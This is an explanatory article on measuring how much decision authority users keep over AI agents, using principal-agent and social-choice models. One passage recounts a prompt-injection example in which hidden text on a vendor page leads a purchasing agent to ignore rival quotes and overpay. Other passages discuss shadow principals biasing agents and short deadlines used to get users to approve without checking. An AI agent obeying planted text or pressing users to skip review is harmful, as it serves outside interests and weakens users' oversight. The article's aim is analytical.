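# Measuring how much decision authority users keep when AI agents act for them

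## Delegation, agency costs and residual control

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools or accounts on a user's behalf, such as comparing flights, filling in forms, paying with a stored card, writing code or moving files. A user who gives an agent a task also gives up some of the decisions within it to the agent, the company that provides it and the platform it works on. Decision authority is the power to settle what happens, including the power to approve, refuse, change or stop an action. Measuring how much of it users keep requires finding out who had that power at each step and who used it. Economists have studied the same kind of delegation between people for about half a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

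Suppose a user asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon in March for less than $1,200 in total, with a return home by Sunday evening. She has set the goal, though loosely. She may also keep the choice among options, if the agent offers her four hotels instead of one, and approval, if it pays for nothing until she says yes. She may be able to stop the agent partway, which helps only if she notices a problem in time. She may also be able to undo its work by cancelling the room or returning the ticket. Whether she can undo a booking depends heavily on other people. If an airline sells only non-refundable fares, for example, she has lost that power over the ticket before the agent starts.

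A user can lose any one form of decision authority and keep the others. For example, if she approves every payment but sees only the hotel the agent picked, she can veto the booking but can't choose among hotels.

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) have a similar list for organisations. They split a decision into initiation (putting a proposal forward), ratification (accepting or rejecting it), implementation and monitoring. They hypothesised that partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits control their agency problems by separating ratification and monitoring from initiation and implementation. The division is the same when an AI agent searches and books while the user approves and checks. The four steps don't include undoing a decision, an omission that matters more when software can complete a purchase in seconds.

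### Principals, agents and what delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, wrote about shareholders and the managers who run companies for them. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons, the principal, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". The user booking a trip is a principal in this sense, but her AI agent is not a person, signs no contract and has no money to compensate her for a mistake. Her contract is with the provider. How the law of agency treats software that exceeds its instructions is a separate question.

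Jensen and Meckling assume that the principal and the agent each act in their own interest, so the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can reduce this conflict of interest at a cost, which Jensen and Meckling divide into three parts.

Monitoring cost is what the principal spends on checking the agent. For the trip, it includes the minutes the user takes to read the itinerary before she says yes. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" more broadly than everyday speech does, and in a footnote they include budget restrictions and operating rules. The $1,200 limit is therefore monitoring, and so is a standing rule, which the user sets in advance to allow, forbid or send back to her a whole class of actions. A standing rule takes effort mostly once, when she writes it, while an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or deny a single action before it runs, takes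 some effort every time.

Bonding cost is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not take certain harmful actions, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. When the agent is software, its provider bears this cost, for example by blocking payments above a limit, keeping a log the user can read, or refunding mistaken purchases. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on the theory of AI agency, similarly translates monitoring and bonding into traces, explanations, constraints and records of the agent's permissions.

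The third agency cost is residual loss. Suppose the agent books a room beside the motorway for $95 a night. The price is within the budget and the dates are right, but the user would happily have paid $20 more to stay in the old town. The agent has broken no rule, but the user is still worse off. Jensen and Meckling express this loss as the dollar equivalent of the principal's reduced welfare after both sides have chosen the best levels of monitoring and bonding. Total agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. A principal who wants to minimise that sum will accept some residual loss, because removing the last few dollars of it usually costs more than it saves.

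The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Jensen and Meckling compare the agent's decisions with those that would maximise the principal's welfare. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* offers "agency loss" as the AI counterpart of residual loss and measures it against the mandate, the record of what a user has authorised the agent to do, rather than against task success alone. The motorway hotel is a loss only on the first baseline. An agent that goes $50 over the limit for a far better flight may cause a loss only on the second, because it breaches the user's instructions but leaves her better off. An auditor can read the mandate but often has no record of the user's own best choice, which she may not even have formed.

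Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, hold that losses arise from delegating to an artificial agent even though it has no interests of its own and so does not shirk or build empires as a manager might. They trace these losses to three gaps: the user cannot write down her objective completely, the agent reads sources that she never sees and might have rejected, and she observes the outcome but not the steps that led to it. In their example, a company lets a purchasing agent reorder supplies, up to 50,000 rupees an order. A vendor's catalogue page contains text instructing any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. The limit on each order did not prevent this. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, does not work on software, so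 users have to rely on checking and built-in constraints.

An agent can fail its user because it serves someone else's interests, as well as because its instructions were vague. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn of "shadow principals", which are developers, platform providers or advertisers whose aims shape an agent that the user believes serves only her. They offer no measurements, but call for systems that could detect such influence. In principle, the two kinds of failure should look different in the data. Vague instructions will tend to produce mistakes in many directions, while a shadow principal would skew the agent's choices in its own favour.

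Agents can also delegate to other agents. The travel agent may hand the hotel search to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that each handover preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − ε, so the probability of losing it over k handovers is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 3%, that probability is about 14% after five handovers and about 26% after ten. The 3% is their assumption, but the risk would compound at any other rate too.

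### What the instructions leave open

No instruction covers every situation. Suppose the airline cancels the return flight while the user is asleep. Only two seats remain, one on Saturday, which would give her one less night in Lisbon, and one on a flight that lands early Monday morning. Her request for three nights now conflicts with her request to be home by Sunday evening, and she never told the agent which matters more, so whoever rebooks the flight will have to decide.

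Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, based a theory of the firm on incomplete contracts. Writing down every action for every eventuality is too expensive, so contracts grant certain specific rights and leave the rest open. Whoever may decide the rest holds the residual control rights, which Grossman and Hart assign to the owner of the asset. In their simplest example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer, and new information makes a further print run profitable. The contract doesn't cover further runs, so the owner of the printing press decides whether the run goes ahead.

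In their formal model, two firms sign a contract and each invests in the relationship. At a later date, they bargain over the decisions that the contract could not specify. Bargaining costs nothing and both sides have the same information, so the firms always reach the efficient decision, whoever owns what. Ownership affects how they split the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest at the start. This is why moving control from one side to the other has drawbacks as well as benefits.

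The assumption of free bargaining fits AI agents poorly. The closest an agent can come to bargaining is to stop and ask the user. If she is asleep and cannot answer before the seats on a flight sell out, residual control determines which flight she takes as well as who gains from it. Grossman and Hart note that a fuller model with costly renegotiation would include inefficient decisions.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed residual control to the power to exclude others from an asset. An owner can decide, for example, who works on a machine or who sees a client list. Their example of a luxury yacht shows how this power can lead others to act in the owner's interest. At a cost of 100 to himself, a chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later strike a deal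 with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than his cost, so he does not learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because skippers are easy to replace. He then expects half, or 120, which is more than his cost, so he learns.

An AI agent needs several assets at once, such as the user's accounts and payment card, the provider's model, and the websites of airlines and hotels. The owner of each asset can shut the agent out. The user's part of residual control is revocation, the power to stop the agent by withdrawing its permission. Revocation is blunt in a way that Hart and Moore's comparison of owners and customers helps explain. The owner of a firm can dismiss one worker and keep the others, while an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A subscriber to a commercial agent is in the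 customer's position, since she can drop the provider but cannot keep the service and replace only the part of the model's training she dislikes. The platform's position differs from both the owner's and the customer's. *Delegation Rights* (2026) extends this property-rights reasoning to agents that operate a user's account on a platform somebody else controls.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes the vendor's role when organisations buy AI systems for decision support. The vendor fixes the model's training, the organisation configures prompts and workflows, and the individual user writes the queries. Neither the organisation nor the user can relax the limits the vendor has set. Park compared versions of an open-weight model before and after alignment training, which tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able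 to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The test scenarios concerned management decisions with serious consequences, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to booking hotels and flights.

Hart later shared the 2016 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Bengt Holmström for contract theory, the subject of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) was an early attempt to apply the theory of incomplete contracts to AI.

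Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this distinction mathematically in 1997. According to Park's summary, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a user who approves the only hotel she has seen may have full formal authority over the choice but very little real authority.

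### Five roles for the user

An agent's developer decides in advance which of these powers the user will have. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user.

| Role | What the user does | Controls the design must include |
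|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular steps | Planning by the user; the agent acts only on her call or with her approval |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can edit its output | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | Supplies preferences and expertise while the agent does most of the work | Means of giving detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
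| Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions she can adjust |
| Observer | Follows the work through activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

On the Lisbon trip, an operator searches for flights herself and asks the agent to summarise the baggage rules. A collaborator books the flights and leaves the hotel to the agent, but can take over the hotel booking halfway through. A consultant may have no direct way to take over, but the agent asks what she wants from a hotel. An approver is shown one hotel and accepts or rejects it. An observer learns from the log where she is staying and can shut the agent down if she objects.

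Feng and colleagues stress that an agent's capability does not determine its level of autonomy. They describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and environment, would handle the same research request at all five levels. A highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before each step, and a mediocre one may do simple chores unattended. The number of tasks an agent completes on a test therefore does not show how much authority its users keep.

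The level also doesn't show how much of their authority users exercise. Two people with the same approver-level agent have the same formal authority, but someone who reads every request and turns some down exercises much more of it than someone who clicks "allow" twenty times without reading. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open questions for approver-level agents, and add that a disengaged user may let risky actions through. An observer ranks below an approver, but one who watches the log closely with the off-switch at hand may have more control than an approver who has stopped paying attention.

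They also propose measuring autonomy through "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting, then with fuller feedback, and so on until the agent passes. The smallest amount of help that suffices determines the level. This would give a number instead of the scale's label, but the number describes how much help the agent needs from a cooperative tester, which may be quite different from how much say a user has in ordinary use. The method also seems to reintroduce capability as a factor, since an agent that needs more help because it is weak lands on a lower level than a stronger agent of the same design.

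### Twenty actions a day

The following hypothetical numbers illustrate the question of how much checking is worth paying for. An agent takes 20 actions a day for a user. On average, one of the 20 (5%) is an action she does not want, and it costs her $40. Checking an action takes a minute of her time, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour.

If she checks nothing, she expects to lose $40 a day. If she checks everything, she spends $10 on checking, and the rest depends on the share *c* of unwanted actions that she catches:

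expected daily cost = 10 + 40(1 − *c*) dollars

At *c* = 0.9 the total is $14, made up of $10 in monitoring cost and $4 in residual loss. At *c* = 0.5 it is $30. The break-even point is *c* = 0.25, where checking saves exactly what it costs, and below that she would do better not to check. Two users of the same product can easily fall on opposite sides of this point, because *c* depends on how carefully each of them reads. It is also linked to the $0.50 cost of a check. A user who clicks through in two seconds makes each check very cheap but probably loses most of its benefit.

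The formula leaves out the cost of refusing wanted actions by mistake. If the user wrongly refuses one in twenty of the 19 wanted actions, and each refusal costs her $5 in delay or a missed fare, that adds $4.75 a day and raises the cost of full review from $14 to $18.75. Full review still beats no review on these figures, but a nervous user who refuses many wanted actions could lose the whole advantage.

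Darapaneni and colleagues work with a similar formula that adds the spread of errors. Let *a* be the share of actions that run without review, *r* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Their expected cost per action is then

*T*(*a*) = *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *β* stands for the way mistakes feed further mistakes when nobody is looking. If *h* is greater than *r*, full review is cheapest. In the example above *h* is $2 (5% of $40) and *r* is $0.50, so that condition holds comfortably. If *h* is smaller than *r* and *β* is positive, the cheapest policy may lie in between. With *β* = 1.5 and *h* at 0.3 of the review cost, it leaves 78% of actions unreviewed; with *h* at 0.8 of the review cost, only 8%.

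The formula has no counterpart of *c*, so it treats every reviewed action as harmless, which is exactly what one would want to check. Darapaneni and colleagues also say that nobody has estimated the formula's parameters for a working deployment.

### Quantities that an observer can record

Both formulas need data, as does any claim about who is in charge. Logs can be used to calculate the share of decisions that the user makes, if they record who settled each point where more than one outcome was possible. But these decisions are hard to count. An agent that buys a ticket has settled the airline, departure time, fare class and cancellation terms, but a log with one entry for the purchase will show one decision. If the user clicked "allow", the log may record that decision as hers.

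The block rate is the share of dangerous or overreaching actions that a person or system stops, where overreaching means going beyond the task the user assigned. When the user does the stopping, the block rate is the *c* of the example. But a standing rule can also stop an action, and so can a filter that the provider runs without the user's knowledge. If the provider does most of the blocking, a high block rate may mean that the user is safe, but it is very little evidence of her authority.

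The burden of checking is the number of checks multiplied by the time each one takes, plus whatever the user loses by refusing actions she wanted. The time needed to stop the agent runs from its first unwanted action until it stops acting. For fast software, the number of actions may be more informative than the number of minutes. The purchasing agent's forty orders, for example, are a better measure of the damage than the month is. Measuring how long people take to use an off-switch requires records of use, since a product specification shows only whether the switch exists.

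Loss against the user's own choice is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because a researcher has to find out what the user would have chosen. One way is to let users pick from all the flights and hotels that were available to the agent, including those it never showed them, and then put a monetary value on the difference between their choice and the agent's. This is practical only for a sample of trips, since a user who did it for every trip would not need the agent.

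## The Aghion–Tirole model of who has the right to decide and who in fact decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked when a superior who may overrule a subordinate actually does so, as with a chief executive and a division manager, or a thesis adviser and a student. They answered that it depends on what each side knows. A superior who knows much less than her subordinate will usually accept what he proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. He then has real authority, although she keeps the right to decide.

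### The principal keeps the right

In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. There are at least three candidate projects, which initially look alike to both sides. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit *B*, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit *b*, such as better career prospects or less work. Each side would lose so much from at least one of the projects that neither would choose at random. If neither side learns anything about the projects, they carry out none and both get zero.

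Both sides then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. She chooses *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises more and more steeply. The agent learns the same things with probability *e*, at his own cost.

The interests of the principal and the agent overlap to a degree α, between 0 and 1. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal receives α*B* on average. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and one brings her *B* while the other brings her nothing. α is then the chance that both sides favour the same project.

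With probability *E* the principal knows the projects and picks her favourite, whatever the agent proposes. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only the agent knows them. He proposes his favourite and she accepts, since α*B* on average is better than nothing. In the remaining cases nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

and the agent's real authority is (1 − *E*)*e*, the probability that his choice goes through.

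To find how hard she should look, consider a slightly higher *E*. In the extra cases where she is now informed she gets *B*, but she gives up the *e*α*B* that she would have got on average by leaving the matter to the agent. Setting the derivative of her payoff to zero gives

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

She looks harder when more is at stake, and less hard when the agent is better informed or shares more of her preferences.

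The agent has a similar condition, (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*), where *g*ₐ is his cost. The more the principal investigates, the less the agent gains by finding anything out, because she is more likely to overrule him. He therefore investigates less. Aghion and Tirole call this a loss of "initiative", and most of their paper is about how a superior can avoid causing it.

### A better agent on the same terms

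This example adapts the model to an AI agent by treating *e* as fixed by the software, so a user cannot make the agent better informed by trusting it more. Let *B* = 1, *g* = *E*²/2 and α = 0.8, so that the user's best choice is *E* = 1 − 0.8*e*. (Aghion and Tirole assume that *g*′(1) is infinite, which keeps *E* below 1. This simpler *g* lacks that property, but *E* still stays below 1 whenever *e* is above 0.) The provider then releases a better version, which raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.9.

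| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The user is informed and decides (*E*) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| The agent decides, its real authority | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Nothing happens | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| The agent decides, and its choice is not her favourite | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Value of the outcomes | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Cost of her effort | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Her payoff | 0.58 | 0.76 |

With the newer version, the user is better off but decides less, although her formal rights are the same. She makes the decision in 75% of completed tasks with the older version and 30% with the newer one.

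Her payoff rises by 0.18, of which 0.14 is time and attention she no longer spends and 0.04 comes from better outcomes. The agent makes about three times as many choices that she would have made differently, but fewer tasks end without a result. With these functions her payoff simplifies to (1 + α²*e*²)/2, which always rises with *e*. Asking users whether they are happier with the new version would therefore not show how much they still decide.

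Running several agents at once has a similar effect. If a user divides her attention among *m* identical agents, the condition becomes (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*mE*). With four agents at *e* = 0.9, she is informed about 7% of each one's tasks, and each agent's real authority rises from 0.65 to 0.84. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm should always overload its managers to some extent, because subordinates work harder when an overloaded manager leaves them alone. This argument fails for software whose *e* doesn't respond to being left alone.

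### Checking after the proposal arrives

In the example the user and the agent investigate at the same time. That fits a user who looks up hotels herself while her agent searches. With an approval prompt she starts looking only when a proposal is in front of her, so her payoff becomes

*e*[*EB* + (1 − *E*)α*B* − *g*(*E*)]

and her condition becomes (1 − α)*B* = *g*′(*E*). The agent's *e* has dropped out of it. With α at 0.8 she informs herself about a fifth of the proposals, whether *e* is 0.5 or 0.9. The better agent still gains real authority, from 0.40 to 0.72, but only because it brings her more proposals. Her share of the completed decisions stays at 20%.

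Aghion and Tirole concentrate on simultaneous investigation because the two versions give essentially the same results for their purposes, but the difference matters for users of AI agents. If a user sees only finished proposals, believing that the agent shares her preferences gives her reason to check a smaller share of them, while greater capability alone does not. At α = 0.95, she would look into one proposal in twenty.

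Urgency also reduces checking. Suppose an online shop has gone down, and an agent proposes a temporary repair that will be useful until engineers restore the site. The owner initially has a 10% chance per minute of working out the best repair herself, and α is again 0.8. The shop stays down while she investigates. In Aghion and Tirole's version with a deadline, without discounting, she should approve the agent's repair without checking it if α/(1 − α), which is 4 here, is at least 0.1 times the number of minutes remaining. So if the engineers will finish within 40 minutes, she does best to click "allow" immediately. An agent or website can therefore get a sensible user to approve an offer without checking it by attaching a short deadline.

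### Handing over the right itself

A principal can also give the agent the formal right. If he is informed, he picks his favourite and she cannot overrule him. If only she is informed, she proposes her favourite and he adopts it. Her payoff is then

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*)

with the condition (1 − *e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*). For the same *E* and *e*, this payoff is lower than the one she gets by keeping the right, by exactly *eE*(1 − α)*B*. The product *eE* is the probability that both sides are informed, and (1 − α)*B* is what she loses on average when his favourite replaces hers. If only one of them knows anything, it makes no difference who holds the right.

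In return, the principal gets a more diligent agent. Let β be the agent's counterpart of α, so that he receives β*b* on average when the principal's favourite project goes ahead. Under delegation, his effort *e* satisfies (1 − β*E*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*). Aghion and Tirole show that he investigates more, and she investigates less, than when she keeps the right to decide.

For a human agent the difference can be large. Suppose *b* = 1, β = 0.8 and his costs are the same as hers. If she keeps the right, the only stable outcome is that she investigates everything and he does nothing, and her payoff is 0.50. If she gives the right away, he investigates everything, she investigates nothing, and her payoff is 0.80. These outcomes are all-or-nothing because of the simple cost function, but the difference has the same direction in the full model.

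With *e* fixed, delegating only lowers the user's payoff, from 0.76 to 0.73 at *e* = 0.9 and from 0.58 to 0.53 at *e* = 0.5. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating is that an employee may accept a lower wage in exchange for a say over matters he cares about, such as how he dresses. This doesn't apply to software, which draws no wage. On this model, then, a user should always keep the right to overrule her agent, even if she will seldom use it. But the model doesn't count the nuisance of holding that right. If keeping it means answering twenty prompts a day, a gain of 0.03 or 0.05 may not be worth the interruptions.

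Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop him or reverse his decision later at a cost. She does so only when she gains more than the cost. If a hotel charges $60 for cancelling, a user will reverse a booking that is $100 worse for her than the one she wants, but accept one that is $20 worse. As cancellation fees rise, she therefore loses control over small matters first.

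### When the agent already knows

An agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has to work to find anything out. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) considered an agent who is better informed than the principal from the start but has different preferences. The principal can keep the right to decide and listen to his advice, or let him decide. Dessein found that she should let him decide as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

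The reason is that advice from someone with a stake in the decision loses detail. Suppose a client uses a human travel agent who earns commission. As far as she knows, the best price for her room is equally likely to be any figure from $100 to $200 a night. The agent knows the right figure but always prefers one $10 higher. If he books the room, the price is always $10 above her best.

Suppose he only advises her. If he gave an exact figure, he would exaggerate it and she would discount it. In Crawford and Sobel's standard 1982 model of such advice, he can credibly say only "low", for anything under $130, or "high". She then picks the middle of the range, $115 or $165. The boundary is $130 because at that point he wants $140, which is $25 from either price, so he has no reason to lie. Her typical (root-mean-square) error is now about $17.60, compared with $10 when he decides. If he preferred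 more than $25 extra, she would learn nothing from his advice, and beyond about $29 she would do better to ignore him and always pay $150 than to let him decide.

This literature is rather unfavorable to approval prompts. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found in *Accept or Reject* that when the only choice is to accept or reject and the agent's bias is small, an uninformed principal who listens to an informed agent gets the same result as one who delegates. A user whose only information comes from the prompt is in a similar position.

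Dessein's result has exceptions. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the advice more informative, and for some degrees of conflict delegation then does strictly worse. A second AI agent with an opposite bias might do the same for a user, though the model doesn't show that anyone could build one. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) also point out, in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, that delegation can do better or worse when the size of the conflict depends on something only the agent knows.

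The central argument applies less clearly to software. In Dessein's model, advice loses detail because the agent distorts it to get his way. An AI agent whose training skews its choices towards expensive hotels may still list every hotel and price correctly when the user asks. She would then lose only the time it takes to read the list if she kept the decision. If the same training also skews what the agent reports, her position is closer to that of the travel agent's client.

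### What people pay to keep control

All these models assume that people want the right to decide only for what it brings them. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested this in the laboratory with a game that closely follows Aghion and Tirole. A principal and an agent had to choose one of many projects whose values neither knew at first. The principal first chose whether to keep the decision or delegate it. Each player then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, in steps of five, which was their percentage chance of learning the value of every project. If both learned the values, whoever held the right to decide could ignore the other's recommendation.

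In some treatments the agent's favourite project also paid the principal well, so she could expect to earn more by delegating. Principals delegated in only about 40% of those cases. They had reasonable expectations of how hard the agents would work, and given those expectations, delegating would have earned them more in the clear majority of cases, so pessimism about the agents' effort does not explain the low rate.

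Fehr and colleagues think that a dislike of being overruled explains much of the reluctance to delegate. Among principals who had delegated and received the same amount from the agent's favourite project, those who had found a better project and watched the agent pass it over were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing. In another treatment, principals who delegated always remained uninformed, so they could not be overruled in this way. Principals delegated more often in that treatment, even though delegation was less profitable.

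The players' effort also departed from the theory. Those who held the right to decide worked harder than was profitable, and this did not fade with experience. Depending on the treatment, 30% to 50% of those without the right made no effort, although a small effort cost almost nothing. Fehr and colleagues suggest that both patterns, and the reluctance to delegate, could come from a wish to avoid regret. The model still predicted well which changes raise or lower effort and delegation.

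If users treat AI agents the same way, some will check too much while they keep control, and many will stop checking once they hand a task over. An agent whose effort *e* is fixed won't work less when its user keeps control, which removes half of the problem found with human agents, but users will still lose interest after they delegate.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), measured how much people value authority beyond what it earns them. The numbers used above can illustrate this. Suppose a human agent has *e* = 0.5 when the principal keeps the right, which gives her 0.58. She breaks even on delegating if *e* then rises to about 0.65. If she refuses to delegate until *e* would reach 0.75, where delegation would give her 0.63, she is giving up 0.05, or about 9% of her 0.58 payoff, to stay in charge. Fear of risk or of regret could produce the same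 refusal, so researchers have to remove or measure those before attributing the 9% to a taste for control. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, build such a taste into a theory of hierarchies in which uninformed superiors may fail to delegate because they enjoy deciding.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof gave managers in a laboratory experiment a wider choice. They could keep the decision and hear a message from a better-informed worker, hand it over completely, or let the worker choose from a restricted list. There were three projects and four possible situations. The manager and worker preferred the same project in three of the situations and had opposed preferences in the fourth. If the fourth situation has a 40% chance, full delegation to a self-interested worker earns the manager 60 points on average. Removing the project that is worst for the manager in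 that situation raises the average to 70, while leaving the worker only one project gives 64.

Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But whether managers delegated at all showed no clear relation to the likelihood of conflict, and they often kept the decision. They lost less by keeping it than the theory suggests, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted their messages only when interests conflicted.

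The subordinates in both experiments were people. A principal who resents being overruled by another player may not mind, or may mind more, when a program picks a different hotel from the one she wanted. Repeating Fehr and colleagues' game with software as the agent would show which. It would also separate the wish to be in charge from the wish not to lose to another person.

### Assumptions that fail for software

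The example fixes *e* because no single user can change it. The provider can change it by spending more on training or on computing power for each task, and may do so if users in general accept what the agent proposes. The agent's condition in the original model might therefore hold roughly for a whole market, but it gives an individual user no reason to check less.

Software has no career to advance or effort to avoid, but its provider can still have a private benefit *b*, such as a commission on certain hotels. Aghion and Tirole show that when an agent can choose whether to pass on information that makes the principal's own investigation easier, the agent gains by doing so only if β is greater than *e*. With β at 0.8, a provider whose agent has *e* = 0.5 gains by helping the user check, while one whose agent has *e* = 0.9 gains by making checking harder. If the provider earns the same whichever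 hotel the user takes, *b* is zero and this motive disappears.

The most doubtful assumption is that an accepted proposal never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Suppose each of the better agent's proposals also carries a 2% chance of a loss of 20, such as a deleted archive or a payment to a fraudster, and that an informed user would avoid this loss. An accepted proposal is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average instead of 0.8. In the version where both sides investigate at once, a user who knows about the risk should raise *E* from 0.28 to 0.64. Her payoff falls from 0.76 to 0.56, slightly less than she had with the weaker but harmless agent. If she doesn't know about the risk and keeps *E* at 0.28, her payoff is 0.50, the same as with no agent. If the possible loss is more than 40, she should refuse every proposal she hasn't investigated.

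Formal authority regains some of its force when the agent can prove what he knows. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider such a case, in which one project would harm the principal. Even if she has investigated nothing, she can refuse to approve the agent's proposal until he shows that it is not the harmful one. A user could likewise demand to see the cancellation terms or the list of files before she approves. This works only if she can verify what the agent shows her, since an agent that has misread the terms may summarise them as confidently as one that has read them correctly.

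### Signs of who decides

Aghion and Tirole consider measuring real authority the key difficulty in testing their theory. They suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom decisions benefit, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and finding out whose favour others in the organisation seek. The purchasing agent in the example by Darapaneni and colleagues would score high on the last measure. The vendor addressed its hidden instructions to the agent rather than to the company's managers, presumably because the agent was choosing the supplier.

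Counts of overruled proposals are the easiest of these to get from a log, but they need a correction because a subordinate who knows that his favourite project will be rejected stops proposing it. Similarly, if a provider trains an agent on users' past refusals, users will refuse less often, even though their preferences still shape what it proposes. A superior may also let a proposal pass although she knows a better one, because she wants a reputation for intervening only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, in which she approves because she doesn't know enough to do anything else.

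All three users would leave the same record, a long series of approvals. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to estimate *E*, the share of decisions in which the user knew enough to choose for herself. The time she spent on a request and whether she opened the details give some evidence of this. A more direct test is to ask her, just after she clicks "allow", what she approved and what the alternatives were.

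## RAND's count of the groups that can settle a decision

Aghion and Tirole's model has only two parties, one of whom may overrule the other. When an AI agent books a hotel room, the booking website can also refuse, and a bank's lending policy or a new law may depend on dozens of people. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe power in groups of any size by identifying which members could settle a matter if they agreed. Writing for RAND, an American nonprofit policy institute, they ask whether people will still be able to shape collective outcomes as AI systems take on more roles in government, the economy and society.

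### Decisive and minimal coalitions

The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is any set of participants. It is decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the group always picks *x* over *y* when every member of the coalition prefers *x*, whatever everybody else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. A participant who is decisive alone is called a dictator. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) also uses this term in studying how to combine conflicting beliefs.

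Suppose five people decide loan applications by majority vote. Any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of three are minimal, because losing any member would leave them short of a majority.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. On the loan committee, every group of three or more can settle an application, and each minimal coalition has three members, all human. Now suppose the bank replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

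| AI seats | Minimal coalitions with humans only | Mixed | With AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change shows only in their membership. After the first two replacements, the AI systems still cannot approve a loan without a human vote, but after the third they can. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect this kind of nonlinear acceleration.

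The table assumes that the AI systems vote independently. If all three are copies of one model and always vote alike, they act as a single participant with three of the five votes. That participant is a dictator, meaning that it decides every outcome however the two people on the committee vote.

### Three ways to lose power

Moon and Boudreaux name three ways AI reduces human agency. Each changes one or more of the set of participants (*N*), the set of options (*X*), and the set of decisive coalitions (*W*), which are the groups that can settle a decision.

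In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in the decision. A person either leaves *N* or stays in it without belonging to any minimal coalition, in which case her vote never affects the outcome. If the bank abolishes two of the five seats instead of filling them with software, two people can approve a loan instead of three.

In AI enfranchisement, an AI system joins *N* and belongs to at least one minimal coalition. This can weaken people even if nobody loses a seat. If two AI systems join the five people, a majority is four out of seven. The people can still approve a loan without the AI systems, but four of the five must now agree instead of three.

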